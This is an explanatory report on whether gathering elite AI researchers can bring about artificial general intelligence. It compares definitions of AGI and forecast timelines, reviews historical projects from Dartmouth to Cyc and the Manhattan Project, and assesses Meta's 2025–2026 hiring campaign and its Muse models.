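# Can gathering top researchers bring about artificial general intelligence, and when do forecasters expect it?

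## What do "AGI", "concentrating talent" and "timeline" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. Several companies are openly trying to build it, and some of them, along with some governments, have bet that gathering many of the best AI researchers will get them there sooner. The idea is as old as the field, which took its name from such a gathering, the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Sceptics argue that today's methods will not lead to AGI no matter who works on them, or that a shortage of computing power limits progress more than a shortage of able researchers does. Forecasts for AGI's arrival range from 2027 into the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because people use "AGI" to mean several different events.

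### What counts as AGI

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that AGI has no agreed definition. Many of the proposed definitions come from the companies that build AI systems. Some people in the industry think a kind of AGI is already here. Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that it exists in current large language models (LLMs), the neural networks, trained on large amounts of text, that underlie today's leading AI systems. Her evidence is that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes code about as well as the company's top engineers.

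The most demanding of the common definitions covers all tasks. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, calls its version high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition leaves out tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Because it covers every other task, the date of HLMI depends on whichever task machines master last, and that task may well be physical. Survey respondents in 2023 thought it would take 17 years for machines to be able to install the wiring in a new house. Machines must also be cheaper than human workers, so one that outperforms a surgeon at ten times the price does not qualify.

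The same survey also asks about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a world with HLMI should be at or near FAOL. Yet the pooled 2023 forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents may have pictured manual work when they read "occupations" and desk work when they read "tasks", or they may have estimated when machines would be adopted, despite an instruction to ignore adoption. The FAOL question also followed questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant, AI researcher), and thinking about real jobs may have made people more cautious. If both terms describe the same event, the gap of almost seventy years comes from how the surveyors asked about it.

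A looser standard is economic. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that can do "most economically valuable work", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition. Language models drafted this synthesis for the research organisation RAND, and its human authors checked it. This kind of AGI could come long before HLMI, because it doesn't require machines to do the work that is hardest to automate. But "most" could mean a share of wages, hours worked or job titles, and the total may or may not include manual work. An AI that did all office work and no manual work would meet the standard on some of these measures and not on others.

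Even careful writers can mix up these definitions. A chapter by Sarma and colleagues defines HLMI as the ability to carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical person, which is wording from an older survey. Alongside this definition, it presents results from the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents had read "every task" instead.

Another type of definition uses a list of tests instead of work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its thinking. It measures this with ten broad abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and speed. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of ability tests. Each ability counts for 10%, and AGI is a score of 100%.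 In the paper's scoring, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) got 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) got 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and questions whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can count as generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. This objection is weaker against the 100% threshold than against partial scores, because a system without lasting memory can never reach 100%. It could still score 90%, and a reader who took this to mean that 90% of the work was done might be badly wrong, since the remaining 10% could be the hardest.

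AGI by this definition could arrive before or after AGI by the economic one. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, which makes their definition easier to meet than HLMI, and they state that the score does not directly predict automation. Companies might automate a great deal of work with systems that still fail the memory tests, or a system might pass every test but lack the specialised know-how that employers pay for.

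François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks, not how well it does tasks it has already practised. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human abilities are themselves too narrow for a standard based on them to be called "general". That may be so, but most forecasts use the human standard because people want to know when machines will be able to do what people do.

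Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition, as Aguilera Briones (2026) shows in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed under definitions based only on task performance. It failed on psychometric tests of the Hendrycks kind and on Chollet's learning efficiency, and it could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so the details deserve some caution. But it is hard to dispute that the result changed with the definition, since the systems were the same throughout.

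### Capability, deployment and effects on society

Two forecasters who share a definition of AGI may still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows, and from when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or national security. An AI researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

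How long the gaps will last is uncertain. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But many people can use a tool before work is reorganised around it, and the factories took so long because they had to reorganise.

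The AI Impacts surveys use the earliest point in this sequence. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". They counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, build a system to do it in less than a year. By that definition, a milestone can be reached before anyone has built the system.

### The inputs to progress, and where talent enters

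Progress in AI depends on four main inputs. Compute is the computing power used to train models, run them and carry out research experiments. Data is the material that models learn from. Algorithms are the methods, and algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute or achieving a new one. Research labour is the work of designing, running and interpreting AI research, some of which AI systems now do. Money matters because it buys these inputs.

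Talented researchers contribute mostly by improving algorithms. They also decide which experiments should get scarce compute, which data to collect and how to keep a training run on thousands of chips from failing. The more a laboratory can advance by scaling, the less it depends on these researchers, though it still needs them. Scaling means adding compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to a method the laboratory already has.

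Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine that only half as much of a given input had been available over the past decade, and to estimate how much AI progress would have been lost. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it least, though they rated every input as substantial. This is only weak evidence against the bet on talent. So many people answered 0% or 100% that the surveyors suspected misunderstandings. The inputs also overlap, because algorithms improve largely through researchers' work, so halving researcher effort would also slow algorithmic progress. And the question was about the amount of effort, whereas gathering researchers mainly changes who works with whom.

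### Three forms of concentration, and three claims about it

Talent concentration means bringing a large share of a field's most productive researchers into one organisation, place or project. A company does this by hiring, mostly from rivals and universities. Hiring changes whose compute the researchers use, which colleagues they talk to and who owns their results, but it doesn't change how many AI researchers there are in the world.

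A national project gathers researchers in one publicly funded government programme, often in secret. People usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A state can recruit people who have never worked on the problem, so a national project may increase the total research effort as well as concentrate it.

In a regional cluster, such as the San Francisco Bay Area, nobody is in charge. Competing employers are close together, so people can change jobs without moving house, and they take their know-how with them. A company that hires many people, then limits their contact with outsiders and keeps their results secret, increases concentration in the corporate sense but may reduce the exchange of ideas in the region.

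People who argue for concentrating talent make at least three claims and often shift between them. The weakest is that it helps one company catch up, a stronger one is that it speeds up the whole field, and the strongest is that it is enough to reach AGI. If Laboratory A trails Laboratory B by a year, hires fifty of B's best people and draws level twelve months later, that is decent evidence that hiring helped A. It isn't yet evidence that the field sped up, because B may have slowed down by as much as A sped up, and A may have spent the year rebuilding what B already had. To show a gain for the field, one would need reason to think that the best system anywhere arrived sooner than it would have if nobody had changed labs.

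The even stronger claim that concentrating talent is enough to bring about AGI holds only if able people working together are the one thing missing. If AGI also requires ten times today's compute, a brilliant team without that compute will have to wait for it. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody is close to having, it's unclear whether putting the best people in one building would help them find it, and it might even make them think more alike.

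### How to read a forecast

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date when a defined level of AI arrives. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2031, 50% by the end of 2038 and 75% by the end of 2060. Her median forecast is 2038 because she thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year. She gives only a few per cent to arrival during 2038 itself, so the median is not a prediction that AGI will come that year. Half of her probability lies between the end of 2031 and the end of 2060, so arrival in 2033 or 2055 would not greatly surprise her. The remaining quarter covers arrival after 2060 and the possibility that AGI never comes.

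The distribution is also lopsided, which a headline reporting only "2038" would not show. She assigns a 25% probability to the seven years after 2031 and another 25% to the 22 years after 2038, or about 3.6 and 1.1 percentage points a year, respectively.

A group's "median" can mean two things. Suppose three forecasters have medians of 2030, 2040 and 2100. The median of their answers is 2040. The other method is to average the probabilities they give for arrival by each year and find when the average reaches 50%. If they give 80%, 50% and 5% for 2040, the average is 45%. If they give 85%, 60% and 8% for 2045, the average is 51%, so the pooled median falls a little before 2045. Grace and colleagues use this second method. They collect three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fit a smooth curve to them and average the curves.

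Some forecasts are conditional. For example, a panel might say that if AGI arrives before 2100, there are even odds that it arrives by 2050. That median of 2050 leaves out every future in which AGI does not arrive this century. If the panel gives a 60% chance of arrival before 2100, its overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of that, or 30%. Its unconditional median is the later date by which the conditional chance reaches about 83%, because 83% of 60% is 50%. If the panel gave only a 45% chance of arrival this century, it would have no unconditional median before 2100. The HLMI forecast is also conditional, since respondents were asked to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption".

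### The forecast "AGI 2027"

Nathan Benaich, a venture investor, publishes an annual survey of AI that ends with predictions for the coming year. Benaich (2026) grades his earlier predictions in *The State of AI Report 2026*, released on 8 October 2026. The State of AI Report's scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027*, lists nine new ones. Eight describe something an observer could look for, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases by AI agents. The ninth reads, in full, "AGI 2027," and doesn't describe what an observer would look for.

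State of AI Report's grading page says every prediction has "a named event, a threshold, a deadline", but this one names an event without setting a threshold. Under the task-performance definition that Aguilera Briones tested, it had come true before Benaich published it. The Hendrycks definition requires a system that scores 100%, including on lasting memory, and the HLMI definition requires machines that beat people on both quality and cost at every task, including wiring houses. The graders could therefore defend recording either a hit or a miss next year. Their middle grade, "partial", doesn't fit because they reserve it for predictions that were right in direction but failed a specific condition, and this prediction doesn't set one.

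The deadline is also imprecise. The forecasts cover the following twelve months and will be graded in the 2027 edition, but if that edition also comes out in October, nearly three months of 2027 will remain. Like the other eight, this forecast has no stated probability, so readers can't tell whether its authors think it nearly certain or just likely enough to bet on.

The scorecard entry "AGI 2027" doesn't define AGI, so readers will supply their own definition. The Hong Kong outlet etnet, in *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, said the report predicts, in a very confident tone, that AI will surpass the broad level of human intelligence in 2027. That is a more definite forecast than the scorecard entry. The project has graded 69 earlier predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Those predictions were about events that could be checked, so their hit rate is little evidence about "AGI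 2027", which nobody can check.

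## What did earlier attempts to gather the best researchers achieve?

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten men to work together for two months. They expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves, "if a carefully selected group of scientists work on it together for a summer". They wrote that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small, but that the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them. If they were right, the field needed able researchers more than it needed better computers.

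### Dartmouth, 1956

The Dartmouth gathering was much looser than its organizers had proposed. The Rockefeller Foundation gave about half the money they had requested. In *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, Grace Solomonoff used the notes of her late husband Ray and another participant, Trenchard More, to reconstruct who attended. Ray listed twenty people, but only he, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky stayed for the full eight weeks, and many of the others came for a day or less. A typical session had between three and eight people. On 7 August McCarthy asked the group about taking on chess as a shared project. Minsky strongly opposed it, most of the others were lukewarm, and the group never agreed on a different project.

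Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stood out at the Dartmouth summer workshop. They came for a few days with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, but they had been working on it for months before they arrived. The workshop mostly contributed by influencing later work. Nathaniel Rochester took Minsky's idea for a geometry-proving program back to IBM and gave it to a new employee, who built it. McCarthy liked the way Newell and Simon stored information in lists but disliked their programming language, and two years later he proposed his own, Lisp. Ray Solomonoff's private summary of the workshop included the line "Got idea of how poor most thought in this field is". He also wrote a paper on how a machine could learn patterns from examples, which grew into a mathematical theory of prediction.

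Looking back in 2006, McCarthy, in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, gave the main reason that the collective work never happened: the participants had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them". He thought the most important result was the idea of AI as a branch of science. The breakthrough towards human-level AI that he had hoped for did not come, and fifty years later he still thought it would take new ideas. (Simon and Minsky were more confident, and went on to predict dates that passed without the machines they had promised.)

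Dartmouth is therefore a poor test of the proposal's claim, because the selected group hardly worked together. But it's hard to believe a better-attended summer would have succeeded. Training a modern large language model takes billions of times more arithmetic than the IBM 704, the room-sized computer Rochester was busy with that year, could have done running nonstop from 1956 until now. The proposers had underrated the importance of hardware. They had also listed neural networks, the distant ancestors of today's models, among their topics. Minsky, who had built one as a student, dropped the approach after that summer. He said this was largely because Ray Solomonoff's ideas about symbols had won him over. His choice was probably sensible given the machines available, but it meant the gathering had drawn an able researcher away from the line of work that succeeded sixty years later.

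### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The Japanese government made a far more disciplined attempt in 1982, when its Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason from stored knowledge instead of merely calculating. Eight companies and a government laboratory took part. ICOT gathered promising young people more than established stars. The Christian Science Monitor's *A byte closer to `thinking' computer* put the staff at 80-odd researchers in 1986, mostly in their twenties and thirties. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reports around 100 young engineers and a total cost of ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

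The Fifth Generation project relied on logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules (Ann is Bob's mother, and a parent's parent is a grandparent) and the computer works out what follows, rather than carrying out a list of steps. The project aimed to build a prototype with a thousand processors that could draw between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, according to an overview by Koichi Furukawa, a computer scientist at Keio University, reprinted in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. The researchers began with an existing language, Prolog, but found that it had no built-in way to work on many inferences at once, so they had to design a new language before they could make much use of parallel machines.

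The engineering went fairly well. The institute built five models of its parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors. ICOT reported that a theorem-proving program ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one, and declared that the project had achieved its initial goal. But a June 1992 New York Times story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project was ending without meeting many of its goals or producing technology that Japan's computer industry wanted, and that the government was offering the software free to anyone who would take it.

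Part of this disagreement is about what the project was for. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that it aimed to do basic research for the whole world and never to make Japanese industry more competitive. Furukawa's account of the planning supports this, and it is a reasonable answer to the complaint about missing products, but it doesn't address the scientific complaint. Ehud Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had believed in the approach from the start, agreed that ICOT had reached its technological goals. But he had hoped that after ten years the superiority of logic programming would be beyond doubt, and the applications showed only that it was practical. He blamed this partly on lack of time, but more on ICOT having developed the applications itself instead of leaving them to people who needed them.

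The project also had trouble with hardware. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Evan Tick (1992), who had worked at the institute, noted that critics could accuse it of naively trying to leapfrog standard microprocessors, which got faster every year. A specialised machine has to beat the ordinary chips on sale when it is finished, and those are much better than the ones on sale when its designers began. Tick saw a less obvious success in the project's effect on its engineers. Those from rival companies talked to one another, an unusual number earned doctorates, and several changed employers, which was rare in Japan at the time.

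A lack of talent doesn't seem to have been the problem here. The engineers built roughly what the planners had asked for, but it turned out not to lead to a thinking machine, and a hundred more engineers would probably have reached the same result sooner.

### MCC and Cyc

The Japanese plan alarmed American companies enough that ten of them, including Motorola and Digital Equipment Corporation, agreed to pool some of their research. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas, which grew to about 400 people. The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) put its budget at about $55 million a year, almost all of it private.

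The founders wanted member companies to lend MCC their best researchers for several years, who would then bring the results home. Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete* describes how this failed. The companies would not part with their best people and offered the ones they could spare. Bobby Ray Inman, the retired admiral who ran MCC, kept turning these candidates down and eventually hired 90% of his researchers from outside. He got good people but lost the link to the companies. Members were wary of describing their problems in detail because their competitors also belonged to MCC, and they often left MCC's reports unread. A Honeywell executive said his company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and got nothing for it.

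MCC also made a poor technical choice. Between 1985 and 1988 its researchers used Lisp in 70% of their programs for computer-aided chip design, but no member company adopted the language. The hardware division did better, with useful work on packaging and connecting chips. The board voted to dissolve MCC in 2000.

Its failure shows that rivals who share a laboratory each have a reason to hold back their best people, so the laboratory gets weaker staff than its founders intended. A company that hires researchers outright, as Meta did in 2025, avoids this problem.

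MCC's most ambitious project tried to give a computer common sense. Douglas Lenat, whom MCC recruited from Stanford in 1984, led a team that wrote down by hand facts so obvious that people don't bother to state them. One example in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) is "You have to be awake to eat." Lenat reasoned that a machine can't learn from text until it understands text, and can't understand text without a great deal of background knowledge. In "the box is in the pen", for instance, a reader knows that the pen must be an enclosure because boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Lenat therefore planned for the team to type in about a million common-sense statements, after which the system, Cyc, would know enough to start reading and learning for itself. He expected it to reach that point in the mid-1990s.

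Before the project began, Lenat and several leading researchers, including McCarthy, Minsky and Newell, estimated that it would take 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. By 1995 Cyc had its million statements, after about 100 person-years of work. Lenat's team, which left MCC as a separate company, continued the project. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Yuxi Liu estimates that it took 40 years, 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce 30 million rules, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Cyc did have some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing using an organisational chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other.

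Cyc is one of the clearest cases of a project that got the labour its planners asked for. The total labour fell in the middle of their estimate, and the system had thirty times as many statements as Lenat had first thought necessary. Liu thinks the company's secrecy and insularity made matters worse, and a more open project might have changed course earlier. But the main limit was the method. Models can now handle sentences about boxes and pens because they learned from enormous amounts of text, the step Lenat thought would have to wait.

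### The Manhattan Project as a model

Unlike Cyc or the Fifth Generation project, the Manhattan Project reached its goal. The United States began work in earnest in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. At Los Alamos, New Mexico, it assembled perhaps the most impressive group of physicists ever to work in one place.

The Manhattan Project's scientists already knew that a bomb was possible in principle. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and physicists soon worked out that each splitting nucleus released neutrons that could split others. By 1940 two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had estimated how much uranium a bomb would need. Their figure was too low, but it showed governments that a bomb was feasible. The goal was also easy to specify, and anyone watching the test could tell whether the bomb had exploded.

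AGI seems to meet neither condition. People who expect scaling to be enough would say that it meets the first, since larger models trained with more compute have become more capable for years. Neither Lenat nor the Japanese planners had a trend like that to rely on, but no accepted theory predicts how much compute AGI needs, in the way that nuclear physics predicted a critical mass, or whether any amount would be enough. The second condition fails more clearly, because today's systems count as AGI under some definitions and not under others. A director could give the project a clear goal by replacing "AGI" with something testable, such as a system that carries out a month of AI research unaided, but critics could still deny that a system that met the goal was AGI.

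The Manhattan Project's budget also weakens its use as an argument for concentrating talent. Los Alamos took only about 4% of the project's roughly $2 billion cost. Most of the rest paid for the huge plants in Tennessee and Washington state that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and the project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. The closest equivalent today is spending on chips, data centres and power stations. The physicists were still necessary. In 1944 they found that plutonium from the production reactors would detonate too early in the simple gun design they had planned, so they reorganised the laboratory around a much harder design, in which explosives crush the plutonium from all sides. Without people able to do that, the plutonium plant would have been close to useless for the war. The best precedent for gathering talent therefore also required enormous physical resources,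 and the basic science came first.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. Its detailed proposals were mostly for long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for giving their supplies priority under defence procurement rules. The commission did not describe a new laboratory like Los Alamos or explain how the government would get researchers to leave those companies. Congress did not create the programme in the following year.

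President Trump invoked the same precedent when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. He told the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform to train AI models for scientific research. The department signed agreements with 24 organisations the next month, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This plan did go ahead, but AGI is not its stated aim, and it mainly pools computers and data, while the researchers stay with their employers.

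### DeepMind, OpenAI and the transformer's authors

The strongest modern evidence that small elite groups can succeed comes from DeepMind and OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the open aim of building AGI, and hired unusually able researchers when few other employers wanted people for that purpose. Its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, and its work on predicting the shapes of proteins won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. OpenAI also began by recruiting top researchers, in 2015. Wired reported that Greg Brockman, one of its founders, used a list of the field's best researchers from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and that nine of the ten people he tried to recruit accepted. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

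DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the front of the field, but neither did so on talent alone. DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 and gained access to Google's computers. OpenAI started as a non-profit, then created a for-profit arm in 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for compute and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year.

People remember the successful attempts to gather top researchers more than most of the failures. Vicarious, a Californian company, was founded in the same year as DeepMind with a similar ambition. In 2022 Alphabet, Google's parent, bought it and split its staff between a robotics subsidiary and DeepMind. Element AI, which Bengio co-founded in Montreal in 2016, raised more than $250 million and was sold four years later, reportedly for less than that. Few people mention either company when they argue about gathering talent. The failures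 that people do remember, such as the Fifth Generation project, tend to be ones that governments publicized heavily. Nobody has a full list of attempts, so although elite groups sometimes succeed, their odds of success are unknown.

Eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, in 2017. They came from several teams, and nobody had assembled them for the purpose. One of them, Noam Shazeer, joined after he overheard colleagues discussing the idea in a corridor, according to Wired. This is decent evidence that it helps to have many good researchers in the same buildings, but it offers little support for hiring a chosen few and giving them a mission.

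All eight had left Google by 2023, most of them to start companies. The transformer had reached Google's rivals before most of them left. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the published design in 2018, when nearly all of them still worked at Google. A company that gathers talented researchers and publishes their results shares much of the benefit with everyone else. In 2024 Google agreed to a deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, with the start-up that Shazeer had co-founded, and he returned to help lead its work on language models. The price reflects how much Google wanted him back and can't be used to estimate how much sooner anyone will reach AGI because of his move.

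## What did Meta and the new laboratories gain by hiring elite researchers?

In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, recruited researchers on a much larger scale than Google had with Noam Shazeer. Meta had released a disappointing model just before the hiring began and has released several other models since, so outsiders can compare its results before and after.

### Llama 4 and the new laboratory

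Meta already had plenty of AI researchers. Its fundamental research laboratory, FAIR, opened in 2013, and in 2023 and 2024 its Llama models were among the best that anyone could download and run. Many people considered Llama 4, released in April 2025, a flop. *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025) describes complaints that Meta had rushed the release and possibly inflated the model's scores, and signs that Meta was falling behind free models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Meta had also been losing people, including Boris Cherny, an engineer who went to Anthropic and created Claude Code, a programming tool.

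Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Meta got 49% of Scale and, probably more important to Zuckerberg, its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who brought several colleagues with him. It's hard to tell how much of the money was for the people and how much was for the stake in the business. Scale lost some of its value when two of its customers, OpenAI and Google, reportedly cut back their work with a supplier now partly owned by a rival.

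On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg announced in a memo that all of Meta's AI teams would join a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), under Wang. (Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people in almost every field.) Fortune obtained the memo, in which Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the hiring felt as if someone were "breaking into our home", and OpenAI began to rework its pay.

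Meta kept hiring after the memo. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), a review of the laboratory's first year by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI among the later recruits. It also lists four people from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that was only months old when Meta began hiring from it.

What Meta paid is much less certain. The best-known figure comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Altman had an interest in making the recruits look mercenary. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, reportedly told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few leadership jobs came with such sums. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta that month, publicly denied getting a $100 million signing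 bonus. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta in October, on terms that neither side has published.

Meta probably made some people nine-figure offers, since several news organisations reported them separately and Bosworth's denial was only partial. But recruits may not receive the full amount, because such packages usually consist mostly of shares that they get over several years and may lose by leaving early. The offers also didn't always persuade people. Goldman mentions a venture investor who had heard of three candidates choosing OpenAI or Anthropic over Meta.

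### The argument for a small team

Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that he had become more convinced that small, "talent-dense" teams were the best way to do frontier research, partly because they can coordinate more easily. The choices that go into a large model depend on one another. For example, a change to the network's design can alter which data works best and how the chips should share the work. A few people who understand the whole system can make these choices faster than a large organisation that has to hold meetings about them.

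The other reason for the hiring was financial. If Meta hired 50 researchers for $100 million each over four years, they would cost $1.25 billion a year, less than 2% of the $72.2 billion that Meta spent on data centres and other capital in 2025. The hiring would pay for itself if the researchers' decisions made that capital even 2% more productive. This is a good argument for a company that already buys that much compute, but it depends on Meta being able to tell which researchers are worth $100 million, and nobody has shown that a company can do that reliably.

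Wired reported in August 2025 that two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month, and that a third researcher, Rishabh Agarwal, who had joined Meta from Google that spring, was leaving too. A few departures from a group of about fifty are too few to judge the whole group by, but they showed that very high pay was not enough to keep everyone.

Meta kept changing the organisation around the recruits. Urwin's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* dates the first reorganisation to 19 August 2025, seven weeks after the memo. Meta split MSL into four teams: TBD Lab, under Wang, for the main models; FAIR for long-term research; one team for products; and one for infrastructure. The next day the Wall Street Journal reported a hiring freeze. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR, products and infrastructure, but none from TBD Lab, where most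 of the expensive recruits worked. Wang said he wanted a more agile and talent-dense organisation, so the argument for small teams was now being used to justify dismissing researchers as well as hiring them.

Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR and was Meta's chief AI scientist, announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company. He had long argued that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and Meta was now putting nearly everything into them. Meta lost little more than a famous critic unless he is right, in which case its campaign to gather the best researchers drove out the one who might have kept it from relying on a single method.

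Researchers also kept moving between the other laboratories. Keenable's *Since 2025, frontier-lab talent has flowed one way* (2026), an inventory that software compiled from public web pages, lists 32 moves between January 2025 and August 2026. Eleven were from OpenAI to MSL, more than between any other pair of organisations. The software may have made mistakes, and it certainly missed unannounced moves. The inventory also lists Shazeer leaving Google for OpenAI in 2026. If that is correct, Google's reported $2.7 billion bought about two years of his time.

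### How far Meta caught up

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company spent nine months rebuilding its AI software "from the ground up". It describes the model as deliberately small, a foundation for Meta to check before it builds anything larger.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing service, combines scores from a range of tests into its Intelligence Index. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that Muse Spark scored 52, behind only one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's best earlier model, had 18 on the same chart. Muse Spark's release therefore moved Meta from more than 34 points behind the leader to fourth place. This comparison makes the recovery look more sudden than it was, because Llama 4 was by then a year old. Its gap to the rival models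 of April 2025 would almost certainly have been smaller.

Muse Spark did worse at longer practical work. On a test of professional tasks, Artificial Analysis gave it a rating of 1,427, against 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The ratings work like those in chess, so this gap means judges comparing the two models' work would prefer GPT-5.4's about four times in five. By Kan and colleagues' harsher account, Muse Spark was behind two free Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks, and since earlier Llama models had led the free models when they came out, one could even call it a step backwards. Evaluators disagreed mainly about which tests should count, but none of them put Meta in the lead.

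Meta improved the model quickly. By mid-July, after Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) had the company within single digits of first place. Kan and colleagues tried that version and thought it was roughly as good as Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model about five months older, at general agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. They did not move any of their own work to it.

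The cleanest comparison is from September 2026, when Artificial Analysis scored all the leading models on version 4.3 of its index. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 53. About fourteen months after Zuckerberg's memo, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, five points behind the leaders and one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's score of 52 in April came from an earlier version of the index with easier tests, so the 48 does not show a decline.

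Meta has released bigger models since. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reports that Muse Wonder, launched on 12 October, equalled or beat its rivals on benchmarks that Meta itself published. Zuckerberg called it "our first frontier model", which suggests he didn't think Muse Spark had been one. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58, and a Google model came next with 50. If Muse Wonder had been scored by then, it was at least eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

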